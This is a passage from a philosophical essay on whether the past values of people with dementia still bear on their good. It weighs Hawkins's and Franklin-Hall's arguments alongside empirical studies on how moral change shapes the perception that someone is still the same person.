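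The principle allows for things that are good only as means. A child may hate broccoli and still benefit from it, because it keeps her healthy enough to play football. Former values can also be evidence of what is good for a person now. A woman who taught music may have forgotten that she played the piano, but if she loves playing when she sits down at one, it is good for her. For Hawkins, though, it makes no difference whether a person rejected a value after careful thought or lost it to a disease.

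One of Hawkins's arguments adapts Parfit's example of the poet. Fariya spent years writing poems and longed to publish them, but then decided to become a critic. She no longer cares about the poems, and publishing them would harm her new career. Hawkins points out that we disregard Fariya's old wish entirely, rather than judging that her new one outweighs it. This is a good argument against treating past selves as having claims of their own, but Franklin-Hall can accept it, because Fariya is answerable for changing her mind.

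Franklin-Hall tests Hawkins's nonalienness principle with a case of his own. Jay abandoned his family because of his drinking, and years later he writes to his daughter Kate to apologise. He wants her forgiveness more than anything else. Kate leaves a message forgiving him, but by then Jay is so ill that it only annoys him, and he dies without recovering. According to Hawkins's principle, her forgiveness did him no good. Franklin-Hall thinks it did, because Jay's annoyance came from his illness and wasn't his real opinion. He says that if we go by people's real opinions, it takes little further argument to conclude that a dementia patient's real opinion lies in the values she never revised.

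The step from Jay's case to Mr Amato's seems larger than that. Jay is still disposed to welcome Kate's forgiveness, and would be glad of it if he felt better for an hour. Mr Amato may have no such disposition left. So Jay's case supports going by a person's stable attitudes rather than passing moods, but it doesn't show that attitudes the person no longer has still count.

In a stronger example from Franklin-Hall, someone maliciously destroys the manuscript of a writer's last book after she has forgotten writing it. This seems to harm her. One could say instead that it wrongs her without making her worse off, or that she suffered her loss earlier, when she became unable to care about the book. Franklin-Hall finds it more natural to say that the book can still matter to her good, and people do make sacrifices to protect their work against such a future. But even if Franklin-Hall is wrong,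 losing the ability to care about the book may have been a great loss to her.

### When someone no longer seems the same person

Families often say that a relative with dementia is no longer herself. In *The Essential Moral Self*, Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols (2014) studied which changes lead people to say this, using five experiments that compared moral traits with memories, desires, perception and other features. In one, people read about a patient who had lost one faculty, such as his memories of his life, his ability to recognise objects or his moral conscience. They thought he was least like himself when he had lost his conscience.

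In another experiment, people judged which traits would go with a person's soul if it moved into a new body. They thought moral traits were the most likely to go. They also thought memories involving other people were fairly likely to go, but not memories of everyday events such as a journey to work. Across the five experiments, people treated moral traits as more essential to identity than any other part of the mind.

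In *Neurodegeneration and Identity* (2015), Strohminger and Nichols surveyed 248 relatives of patients, most of them spouses or partners. The patients had Alzheimer's disease, frontotemporal dementia (which often changes how people behave towards others) or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (which mainly affects movement). They asked relatives, among other things, whether the patient ever seemed like a stranger. Relatives reported the greatest change of identity in frontotemporal dementia and the least in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis. Moral change was the main predictor of perceived identity change, while memory loss had no measurable effect. Perceived identity change also accounted for the link between the type of disease and how much the relationship had suffered.

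The same relatives rated both the patient's moral traits and his identity, so a wife whose husband had become cold towards her might have rated him lower on both. But the results do show something about loss, because when a patient seems like a stranger, his family may lose their relationship with him while he is still alive. If he has become callous, his outlook may also be worse.

Judgements about whether a patient still seems the same person don't show how much the patient has lost, though. A woman who forgets her children's childhoods but is as kind as ever may seem entirely herself, though she has lost some of what she treasured most. Mr Amato might seem just as much himself, so we can't use these judgements to decide whether his old concern for privacy still counts. A cruel man might also seem like a different person if dementia made him gentle, but few people would want his cruelty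 back. In Newman, Bloom and Knobe's studies, people tended to see whatever they themselves approved of as part of someone's true self, which suggests a further reason for caution.

Stephanie Chen, Oleg Urminsky and Daniel Bartels propose a different explanation in a 2016 paper. They suggest that a change disrupts identity more when people think the changed feature is causally connected to many of the person's other features. In three experiments, they measured and manipulated people's beliefs about these connections. People saw a change as more disruptive when they believed the feature had more connections, whether they were judging themselves or others. Moral traits may therefore matter so much partly because people think many other features depend on them.

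These connections, if people are right about them, can help to predict further losses. Suppose Ms Bell keeps the heirlooms, remembers birthdays and telephones her cousins every Sunday out of loyalty to her family. If she lost only her interest in the heirlooms, she might go on doing the rest. If her loyalty faded, she would probably lose interest in all three, and Claire would have reason to worry about much more than the missing heirlooms.
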